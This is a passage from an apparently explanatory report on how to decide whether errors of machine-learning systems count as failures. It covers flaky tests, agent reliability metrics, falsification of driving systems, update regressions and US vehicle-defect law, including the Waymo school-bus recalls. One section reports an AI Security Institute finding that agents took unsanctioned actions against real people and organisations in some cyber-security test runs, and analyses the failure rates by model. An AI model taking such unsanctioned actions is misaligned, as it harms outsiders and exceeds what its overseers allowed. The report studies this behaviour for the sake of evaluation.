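They average the posterior over 100 resampled sets of networks, then check whether the average is closer to the posterior of a mutant that is always killed or one that is never killed. For deletions of 9% and 12%, the average lies midway between the two, so they find no evidence either way. For 31%, the evidence that the mutant is killed is very strong. The estimates became fairly stable with about 190 networks per condition. Training that many is practical for a small digit classifier but not for a model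 that takes weeks to train.

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, object that deleting training data is not mutation testing. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training examples are the tests and the trained model is the program. Deleting examples therefore changes the tests, which mutation testing should leave alone while it alters the program. Mutation testing also assumes that the program is nearly correct. They consider this ill-defined for a model, because a perfect score on the training data suggests overfitting and even a perfect score on new data does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

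Tambon and colleagues reply that training data determine what a network learns, so they are part of its specification, and changing them produces a different program. The dispute is mostly about what to call the method. A supplier can still use the comparison to check whether its test photographs would reveal that a batch of night images was missing from the training data, provided it trains enough networks.

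### Bounds for tests that sometimes fail

An automated test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, studied 75 bug reports and code changes that dealt with flaky tests. In 45 of them, the cause was randomness in the algorithm itself. One test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20. The program chose some moves at random, so the test occasionally failed even though the code had not changed.

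Developers can make such a test repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. In one project, they fixed the seed and required a result of exactly 0.18085284531116486. A harmless change to the code can make this test fail, and the test will miss any fault that appears only with other seeds. More often, developers loosened the bound, for example from 0.06 to 0.07.

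The researchers' program, FLASH, runs a test with different seeds and records the value that the test checks. It starts with 30 runs and adds more, up to about 500, until the average of the first tenth of the values is close to the average of the last half. It then estimates the probability that the value will cross the test's bound. Counting only passes and failures would miss how much the values vary, because a test may pass 100 times in a row even when they vary widely. FLASH found 11 previously unknown flaky tests in the 20 projects studied, and the developers confirmed 10 of them.

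A later program, FLEX, also proposes a new bound. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, use extreme value theory, which hydrologists apply to floods. FLEX looks only at values above a high threshold *u* and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. In the simplest case, the curve is exponential:

Pr(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ e^(−*y*/*σ*)

Here *X* is the value the test checks, and FLEX estimates *σ* from the data. One test required a measure of error to stay below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. From only 100 runs, FLEX estimated that 99.9% of the values lie below 0.2, and a million further runs confirmed this. The researchers proposed 0.2 as the new bound, and the developers accepted it. A bound of 0.3 would have let 99.99% of runs pass, but the researchers considered it too extreme.

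FLEX proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests. It suggested a new bound for 19 of them and rerunning the other nine after a failure. The remaining seven tests already had looser bounds than FLEX would have set. The researchers submitted 19 fixes to developers, who accepted nine and rejected six, while four were still pending.

A serious limitation of FLEX is that it assumes the code is correct. One test required two versions of a model to give nearly identical predictions, with a tolerance of 0.00001. FLEX suggested a tolerance of about 3.27, which led the developers to inspect the code and find a bug. A bound estimated from a program's own outputs can reveal that the program has changed, but to establish whether the original outputs were good enough, somebody has to state a requirement that does not depend on them.

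Rerunning can hide faults too. The usual tool reports a failure only if every run fails. If a test fails by chance with probability *p*, and the developer wants it to pass with probability *C*, FLEX sets the number of runs to:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *p*, rounded up

For the test that failed in 17 of 500 runs, three runs are enough for *C* = 99.99%. But if a new fault makes the same test fail half the time, it will still pass 87.5% of the time under this rule.

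### At least once or every time

Rerunning a test until it passes shows only that the system can succeed. Researchers who evaluate agents distinguish this from succeeding every time. They write *pass@k* for the probability that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and *passᵏ* for the probability that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *s*, the two are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ and passᵏ = *s*ᵏ

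With *s* = 80% and three tries, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass³ is 51.2%. Pass@3 is useful if someone can recognise the successful try, as a programmer can with automated checks that reject bad code. The toll operator sends each driver the model's first answer, so it needs pass³, the chance that all three tries are right.

Testers estimate passᵏ by running each task more than *k* times. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the usual formula for a task that succeeds in *c* of *n* runs:

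passᵏ for one task = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

This is the share of all sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs and *k* = 3, the share is 4/10, or 40%. Testers then average this share over all tasks.

In the 20 runs per task of *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the two measures were far apart for several models:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 |
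|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The estimates in the right-hand column are somewhat high. GPT-5.2 succeeded all 20 times on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The table's estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still contributes 36%, whereas it would contribute nothing under *WRIT*'s formula.

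Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass²⁰ at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it was fifth in average success, at 58.3%. If Astra had succeeded 58.3% of the time on every task, its chance of 20 successes in a row on any given task would have been about 1 in 50,000. It must therefore have solved nearly half the tasks almost every time and failed most attempts at the rest. Failures concentrated on particular tasks are easier to find, because a tester who picks such a task will see a failure within a few runs.

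Coding agents show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) to pass³ (success in all three). *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models with two kinds of supporting software on 17 engineering tasks, five times each. The best pass³ was 78.8%, and the setups more likely to succeed at least once were not always more consistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

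Inconsistent agents also make regression testing harder. Suppose the operator updates its language model, and correct answers to one test letter fall from ten in ten to eight in ten. If the update made no difference, two wrong answers among the 20 would both come after it 24% of the time. This drop on one letter is therefore weak evidence that the model has got worse.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change. The test ranks the changes by size, then compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the declines. If six letters each drop from ten correct answers to eight and all the others stay the same, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2/2⁶, or 3.1%. A small decline that repeats across letters can be significant even if the decline on any single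 letter is not.

A tester who reruns only the tasks that passed before an update will tend to see a decline even if the update made no difference, because some passes are lucky. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* repeated tasks from an earlier run. Among tasks first recorded as passes, the scores that changed fell on average, and among recorded failures they rose. The average over all tasks hardly changed.

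### Unstable simulators

In principle, a driving simulator gives the same result every time it runs the same scenario with the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists reasons why results can still differ, including physics calculations, camera image rendering and programs that run in parallel. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used simulator, to be potentially flaky. The causes included bugs in the simulator.

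*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower figure, 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers left the flaky tests out of their data, which avoids contradictory results but may remove the most informative scenarios. For example, if a car passes a barrier with two centimetres to spare, a tiny difference in timing can decide whether it touches the barrier, and the same manoeuvre would probably be dangerous on a road.

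A tester can repeat such a scenario and report a failure rate instead of discarding it. If the car collides in three of ten simulations, the 95% lower bound on the collision rate is 8.7%. This bound applies only to one scenario in one simulator, so the tester needs many different scenarios to estimate how often the car collides in general.

The tester also has to find out where the variation comes from. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* studies one system with randomness in its algorithms and another with variation in the infrastructure that runs it. If the car's software makes random choices, the collisions are part of its behaviour and count as failures. If the simulator delivered camera images late, the tester should check whether the delays were longer than the car's specification allows. A collision after a permitted delay still counts as a failure,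 because a real camera can also be slow.

Patterns across many scenarios may be more stable than single results. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Jodat (2026) ran the same sets of tests ten times and derived readable rules from the results to predict which tests pass. Simulator flakiness had little effect on these rules.

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot reveal errors that the simulator makes every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same test can give different results in different simulators, and describes running tests in two simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree. Agreement is still limited evidence, because both simulators may share an error, such as making wet roads less slippery than they are. If the simulators disagree, the tester may have to repeat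 the manoeuvre with a real car on a test track.

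## When does one wrong output count as a failure by itself?

A rate requirement gives every wrong output the same weight. Under several other criteria, whether a single wrong output counts as a failure depends on what it caused, whether anyone had forbidden it, how much harm it could do, whether a person would have got the case right, or whether the system's previous version did.

### Consequences for the whole system

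In their survey of 70 papers on testing ML-based systems, Riccio and colleagues complain that researchers often treat every misclassification as a failure. They call single mispredictions "suboptimal definitions of failures" because many have no effect on the whole system. If a self-driving car's model outputs one wrong steering angle, the rest of the car may compensate, but in another situation that error can start a chain of wrong outputs that ends in a crash. They therefore want testers to judge a test generator by the system failures it reveals.

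To apply this criterion, a tester has to find out whether the model's output made a difference. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give a procedure for this. *Falsification* is the search for an input on which a system breaks a formal requirement. Their main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. The requirement is absolute:

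for every time *t*, dist(*t*) > 0

Here dist(*t*) is the distance between the two vehicles. The car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres away. Radar measures distances of up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a neural network that looks for a vehicle in the camera picture. The number of possible pictures has more than four million digits, so nobody can test them all. The procedure narrows the search in five steps:

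1. Replace the network with a perfect one and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. If the car crashes, the network is not to blame.
2. Replace the network with one that is always wrong and simulate again. If the car still stops in time, it does not need the network.
3. Keep the combinations in which the car is safe with the perfect network but crashes with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the *region of uncertainty*.
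4. Search for pictures from this region that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the whole car with the real network on those pictures, and see whether it crashes.

The region of uncertainty is *U*⁺ \ *U*⁻, where *U*⁺ is the set of combinations that are safe with the perfect network and *U*⁻ is the set that are safe with the always-wrong one.

For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, distance and brightness. AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to recognise cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues then simulated misclassified pictures from the region of uncertainty. The score below is positive if the braking car avoids a collision and negative if it crashes.

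| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | crash |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no crash |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no crash |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no crash |

Dreossi and colleagues call the errors in the last three runs "benign". To check that the error caused the crash at 27 mph, they moved the vehicle ahead to one side, where the network should recognise it. The score rose to 9.09, which means the car stopped in time.

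Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car 4.88 metres ahead. The test vehicle crashed from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, but it would have crashed even with a perfect network, because the braking system uses only radar at that distance. To blame the model for a crash, the tester therefore has to show that the right output would have prevented it.

The same procedure works for the toll plaza, where the axle sensor and the clerk catch a misread five-axle lorry. But a small lorry has two axles, like a car, so the sensor does not reveal when the system mistakes one for the other. If nine of the 12 misread vehicles in the inspector's sample of 200 have three or more axles, and the clerk corrects those, only three drivers pay the wrong rate.

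However, a model that is sometimes wrong can be worse than one that is always wrong. Suppose that once the camera has disagreed with the axle sensor 100 times in a row, the billing software switches it off and leaves every charge to the clerk. An always-wrong camera would soon be off, and the plaza would charge almost everyone correctly. A camera that is wrong one time in ten would stay on and keep misreading small lorries. We would conclude from step 2 that the plaza does not need the camera to be right, and the search would miss these errors.

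The result also depends on the chosen requirement. If a rule forbids only collisions, a car that brakes hard for no reason does not violate it. Dreossi and colleagues do not claim to prove a system correct, because a search that finds no crash may have missed one.

A harder objection is that consequences depend on luck. At 25 mph, the car in the table crashed from 40 metres but not from 45. A tester who discards the error at 45 metres as benign loses evidence of the weakness that causes the crash at 40. Errors that are harmless one at a time can also cause harm together, as when the camera refers so many photographs to the clerk that he approves them unread. The tester can judge from the consequence whether the system failed on this occasion, but she still needs the benign errors to assess the component. A supplier who sells the same model to several operators may have no other evidence,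 because an error that one plaza corrects may reach the bill at another.

How far the two counts differ depends on the surrounding system. In a second simulation, Dreossi and colleagues had a car brake whenever a network detected a cow. The network classified 95% of the validation pictures correctly, and the car had no backup radar. When they ran simulations with misclassified pictures, most ended in a collision.

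### Outputs that must never occur

An operator can also forbid an output regardless of its consequences. Suppose the toll road ends in a tunnel that fuel tankers must not enter, and the camera controls the barrier. If the contract sets an absolute requirement that no tanker may pass, the first one that does is a failure, even if it drives through the tunnel without incident. Applying this criterion therefore requires no simulation.

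The difficulty is that a trained model can hardly ever promise this. If 10,000 tankers arrive each year and the camera misses each with probability *r*, the chance of ten years without a breach is:

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

For this to be at least 95%, *r* must be no more than about one in two million. By the zero-failure formula, the supplier would need about 5.8 million tankers without an error, or 584 years of traffic, to show such a rate with 95% confidence. Even then, it would have shown only that a breach is unlikely.

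The supplier can reduce the risk by making the camera stop every vehicle that looks even slightly like a tanker, but can eliminate it only by never letting the barrier open. The stricter setting would also leave harmless lorries queuing at the barrier, much as the age-estimation software sent adults to a shop assistant.

A safeguard around the model is often cheaper. Suppose the operator installs a scale in the road, and the barrier opens automatically only for vehicles under 3.5 tonnes. An attendant checks everything heavier. A fuel tanker weighs more than that, so the camera cannot let one through, even if it is always wrong. The operator can confirm this with the second step of Dreossi and colleagues' procedure. If two million lorries arrive each year and each check takes ten seconds, the checks take about 5,600 hours a year. The requirement now also depends on the scale and the attendants,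 which can fail. But engineers can test the scale with known weights and keep the barrier shut whenever the scale gives no reading.

A safeguard may be only partial. In the emergency-braking example, radar covered the last 30 metres in all three crashes in the table, but the car did not stop in time. A safeguard that relies on the model's own confidence is weaker still. If the barrier calls an attendant only when the camera's answer has a probability below 99%, a tanker classified as a bus with a probability of 99.9% would pass without a check. Grossmann and colleagues warn that people often mistake such output probabilities for the model's confidence, although a network can be uncertain even when the value is high.

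A ban therefore makes most sense for the whole system, because ordinary engineering can enforce it there. A ban on the model alone mostly guarantees that the model will eventually fail.

### Severity

Safety engineers usually compare errors by *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity and added up. Grossmann and colleagues name three factors that determine the risk from an ML component: how often its surroundings expose people to a hazard, how severe the hazard is, and how the component behaves statistically. They propose recording test results in a "risk tensor", which is a table with three indices, one for each factor. They leave the final assessment to each application. One way to combine the entries is:

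expected harm = Σᵢ Σⱼ *φᵢ* · *pᵢⱼ* · *sⱼ*

Here *φᵢ* is the share of inputs from situation *i*, *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that the component's behaviour in that situation leads to harm of class *j*, and *sⱼ* is the severity of that harm.

Suppose the operator has not installed the scale, and a missed tanker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fire that would cost €500 million. The expected harm per missed tanker is then €5,000.

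| Error | Vehicles at risk per year | Error rate | Expected harm per error | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charged as a lorry | 8,000,000 | 1% | €10 | €800,000 |
| Lorry charged as a car | 2,000,000 | 2% | €10 | €400,000 |
| Tanker let into the tunnel | 10,000 | 0.1% | €5,000 | €50,000 |

This calculation has an advantage over an error rate because it gives a missed tanker 500 times the weight of a wrong charge. The operator can also use it to find where a small gain in accuracy would save the most money.

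But expected harm can fall even as a catastrophe becomes more likely. Suppose an update halves the number of wrong charges but misses ten times as many tankers. The expected harm falls from €1.25 million to €1.1 million a year, while the chance of a fire in the tunnel rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year. Unlike a wrong charge, which the operator can refund, a fire can't be undone, and the people in the tunnel gain nothing from more accurate bills.

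Defenders of expected harm can reply that the operator has set the cost of the fire too low. At a cost of €5 billion, the same update would raise the expected harm from €1.7 million to €5.6 million. That is correct, but the decision then depends on the cost and probability of a fire, and a test of the camera cannot measure either.

The risk tensor avoids this problem because it keeps its entries separate until someone adds them. The operator can therefore set a separate limit for the most severe harm, such as at most one missed tanker in a million. Under this limit, the chance of missing any of the 10,000 tankers in a year is at most about 1%, so a single miss meets Grossmann and colleagues' requirement of statistical significance.

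The same event can count as a failure when judged by severity but not when judged by consequence. Nearly every missed tanker passes through the tunnel without damage, so an operator who counts only fires would record no failure in those cases. An operator who counts dangerous situations would record a failure for every missed tanker and learn much sooner that something is wrong.

### Ten runs in 122

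The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to judge a small number of serious events in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security test. There were 19 such actions. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. The counts by run are therefore:

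| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

One run in which an agent acted against outsiders was enough to conclude that something had gone wrong, whatever the rate, because nobody had set a tolerable share of such runs. AISI similarly writes that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and that this alone "warrants attention".

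The rate becomes useful for deciding what to do next. If both named models were equally likely to act this way, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur only about 2% of the time, according to an exact test. That suggests a real difference between the models, but AISI reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, so the runs were not fully independent and the 2% overstates the evidence. The overall share of 8% means little because it depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5.

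The other five models had no failures, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. After changing Mythos 5, a developer would need 13 clean runs under the same conditions to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 21%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Neither result would apply outside this test, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

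### What a person would have recognised

Two of the best excuses for a wrong output are that the input contained too little information and that the reference answer was wrong. If people recognise a car in a frosty photograph at a glance, the first excuse clearly fails and the second probably does too, so a system's error on that photograph looks inexcusable.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn this idea into a testable requirement. They altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blurring them or changing their brightness. About 2,000 online participants viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For photographs from ImageNet, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind of alteration and had five people judge each image, which produced 80,000 answers. No participant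 saw two versions of the same photograph.

The researchers measured each alteration on a scale of visual change that starts at 0 for changes that people cannot see or that improve the image. They then looked for the point at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. This point was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and only 0.48 for altered colours. Up to that point, a model has to satisfy:

accuracy on altered images ≥ accuracy on original images

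A second requirement is that the model keep its original answer on altered images as often as it does on images with hardly any visible change. Checking this requires no reference answers, because it compares the model's answers before and after the alteration.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds like 13 failures, but the researchers put the burden of proof on the model. With added noise, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper 95% bound on the fall is:

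0.45 + 1.645 · 0.61 = 1.45 percentage points

ResNet50 would have passed only if this upper bound had been zero or less. The lower bound is −0.55, so the data are compatible with no fall. As with the toll camera that made 12 errors in 200, the data don't establish whether ResNet50 meets the requirement. Other results were much worse. One classifier for small images fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the researchers changed the contrast.

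Despite its title, the paper judges a model by rates, and a single misread image does not count as a failure. People's answers determine which alterations the model must withstand. A stricter reading, which required the model to be right on every image that people recognise, would be very hard to meet. In the noise test, ResNet50 misclassified about five in 1,000 of the unaltered photographs.

The requirement also doesn't test whether the model is accurate enough to begin with. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 satisfies the first requirement even though it gets only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones right. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate. The thresholds also depend on how many people took part in the study. With fewer participants, the researchers would have detected the drop in human accuracy only at larger changes to the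 images, so the models would have had to withstand more.

People are a poor standard for tasks they do badly. Nobody can see an unlit lorry at night, but the toll operator may have bought an infrared camera for that reason. An attendant might also fail to recognise a fuel tanker covered in snow, but the operator would still want the barrier to stay shut. The human criterion is therefore more useful for showing that an error was avoidable than for excusing one.

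### Errors that an update introduces

Users may judge a wrong output by what the previous version did. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails is a *regression*, and developers usually fix it before they release the new version. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, apply this idea to image classifiers. They call an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is:

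NFR = (number of inputs where old = *y* and new ≠ *y*) / *N*

Here *y* is the reference answer and *N* the number of inputs. An input that the new model corrects is a *positive flip*.

The case for counting negative flips is strongest when people or other programs rely on the old answers. Suppose the old toll camera always classified a plumber's van correctly, and the new one classifies it as a lorry. The plumber drives past every morning, so he will pay too much every morning, even though the new camera is more accurate on average. Yan and colleagues report that a new model can also break the software that processes its outputs, which is why companies seldom update their models.

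Negative flips occur even when the model does not get worse on average. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy is right on half of the images where they differ, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of all images. The table below shows further ImageNet results for a smaller network, ResNet-18, and a larger one, ResNet-50.

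| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Small network to large network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% |
| 16 small networks to 16 large ones | 26.07% | 22.20% | 1.64% |

In the third row, out of 50,000 images, the larger network gets about 2,400 wrong that the small network got right, and gets about 4,600 right that the small network got wrong. If every negative flip were a failure, developers would have to reject this update and almost any other. They could always avoid negative flips by keeping the old model, with all its mistakes. Replacing the small network with the large one caused fewer negative flips than retraining the small one. So even thousands of negative flips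 do not show that the new model has a particular flaw.

Developers can reduce the number. *Focal distillation* adds a penalty during training if the new model's outputs differ from the old one's:

penalty = Σ (*α* + *β* · [old model correct]) · distance between old and new outputs

The bracket is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, the penalty for departing from a correct old answer is six times the penalty for departing from a wrong one. For the larger network, this avoids about 1,000 negative flips but adds about 235 errors overall. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks avoids more negative flips and also lowers the error rate, but Yan and colleagues think it requires too much computation for large-scale use.

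Averages hide other kinds of regression too. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also addresses updates that make a model easier to fool on inputs where the old model was robust. Researchers are still looking for better remedies (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025).

The toll operator can use a rate for most vehicles. Suppose the old camera misreads 200 of 10,000 vehicles and the new one misreads 150, but 100 of those 150 are negative flips, meaning the old camera read them correctly. The new camera therefore corrects 150 of the old camera's errors, and McNemar's approximation gives (150 − 100)²/250 = 10. This is well above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the new camera is significantly better. The test uses the number of negative flips but does not limit it, so the operator has to set that limit separately.

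The operator can make an absolute rule for a few inputs. The contract could list vehicles that every new version must classify correctly, such as fuel tankers and vehicles whose drivers have already had a refund. One negative flip on the list would then stop the update. As with any test set, the supplier should not see the photographs used for this check.

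## How do regulators and courts decide that errors amount to a defect?

A toll operator can set its own error limits in a contract, but for cars, medical devices and other products that can injure people, lawmakers and courts decide which errors oblige the maker to repair, report or pay. Some rules depend on the number of errors, some on a single event, and several on both.

### A "significant number" of wheels

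Since 1966, US law has required vehicle manufacturers to notify owners of safety-related defects, and a 1974 amendment made them pay for the repair. The statute doesn't specify how many failures make a defect. The leading answer comes from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975).

General Motors (GM) fitted 810,000 wheels of one type to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician projected that the government could have collected reports of 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner it knew of. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. GM replied that only failures within its specified load limits should count, and that owners had overloaded their trucks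 with campers.

The court rejected both positions and held that a component has a defect if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading. Failures caused by gross abuse, such as loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds, or by ordinary ageing and wear don't count.

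The court used "significant" to mean any number that is more than trivial, not statistically significant, and said that the number need not be a substantial percentage of the components produced. The 436 reported failures amount to 0.05% of the wheels and the projected 1,503 to 0.19%. The wheels would easily have met a 1% limit, but GM never denied that the number of failures was significant.

The court considered severity in two ways. First, whether the number of failures is significant depends partly on the component's importance to safe driving, so fewer failures are needed for a more important component. The failure rates of the component and comparable ones also matter. Second, the government must show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. Senators had included the word "unreasonable" so that regulators would weigh safety against cost. In *United States v. General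 Motors Corporation*, a later case about whether a defect was related to safety, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the government should have won without a trial.

Much depends on who has to prove what, as in a statistical test. If a part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures, without explaining them. The manufacturer must then prove that gross abuse caused them. The court sent GM's case back for trial to give it the chance to do so, because some of the owners' statements described heavy overloading.

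The failures must also come from a defect that the whole class of vehicles shares. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), which concerned the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated that a "non-de minimis" number of failures is enough, but required that the defect have caused them. The government lost both there and on appeal, in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), because it had not proved a class-wide defect.

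That part of the proof is usually easier with software. If every car runs the same program, a flaw in the program is in every car, even if only a few have been in the situation that reveals it.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes.

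The file also records that Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA concluded that with so much driving there had probably been other similar incidents, so it did not treat one incident in 100 million miles as negligible.

There had been, although the number depends on who was counting:

| Who counted | Events | Period |
|---|---|---|
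| NHTSA, when it opened the case | 1 incident | 22 September 2025 |
| Waymo, in its recall report | 12 citations linked to the software flaw | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin's school district | 19 violations, then a 20th | school year to 1 December 2025 |
| Atlanta's school district | 6 violations | up to early December 2025 |

Austin's school district could count violations well because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (School Transportation News, 2026). In a letter to Waymo, the district calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week and said that five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. An NHTSA official then asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district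 had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that Waymo refused.

Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the release, the software in some stopped cars determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved them on to clear the road. Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%. It had already updated all of them between 5 and 17 November, and it reported no collisions.

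The report describes the defect as something the cars would do "in certain circumstances", but gives no rate or limit. Waymo's later recalls follow the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that may enter motorway construction zones at speed.

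In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Encounters are a much better denominator for a violation rate than miles, because most miles have no school bus in them. In January 2026, Waymo told Education Week (2026) that its cars met school buses thousands of times a week. With 2,000 encounters a week, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of less than one in 1,000. But that calculation divides the violations recorded in one city by the encounters in all cities, so the true rate must be higher unless no other city had any violations.

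### What happened after the fix

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. According to the preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. An evaluation of the software alone might not have counted the error, because a person made it, but the car still broke Texas law.

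On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote that it had identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The notice gives no total, and Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the figure is hidden in the filing. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

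The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. The flawed release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA's query came almost a year later. Suppose the cars drove for nine school weeks before the fix and 35 after it, and the fix prevented 70% of the violations that would otherwise have occurred. There would still be 10.5 violations after the fix for every nine before it. To judge how much the fix helped, NHTSA needs the number of encounters in each period.

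Under the 1975 test, though, a large improvement isn't enough if a significant number of failures remain. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. If many resulted from wrong answers by remote assistants, the update may have fixed the original flaw but left a different one. The query has not yet produced a finding on either point.

A single event can also prompt an investigation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation into that collision. Opening an investigation requires much less evidence than proving a defect.

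### Total harm or the conduct of one driver

Waymo's main defence was its overall record. It told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. If the figures are right, replacing a Waymo car with an average human driver would probably injure more people.

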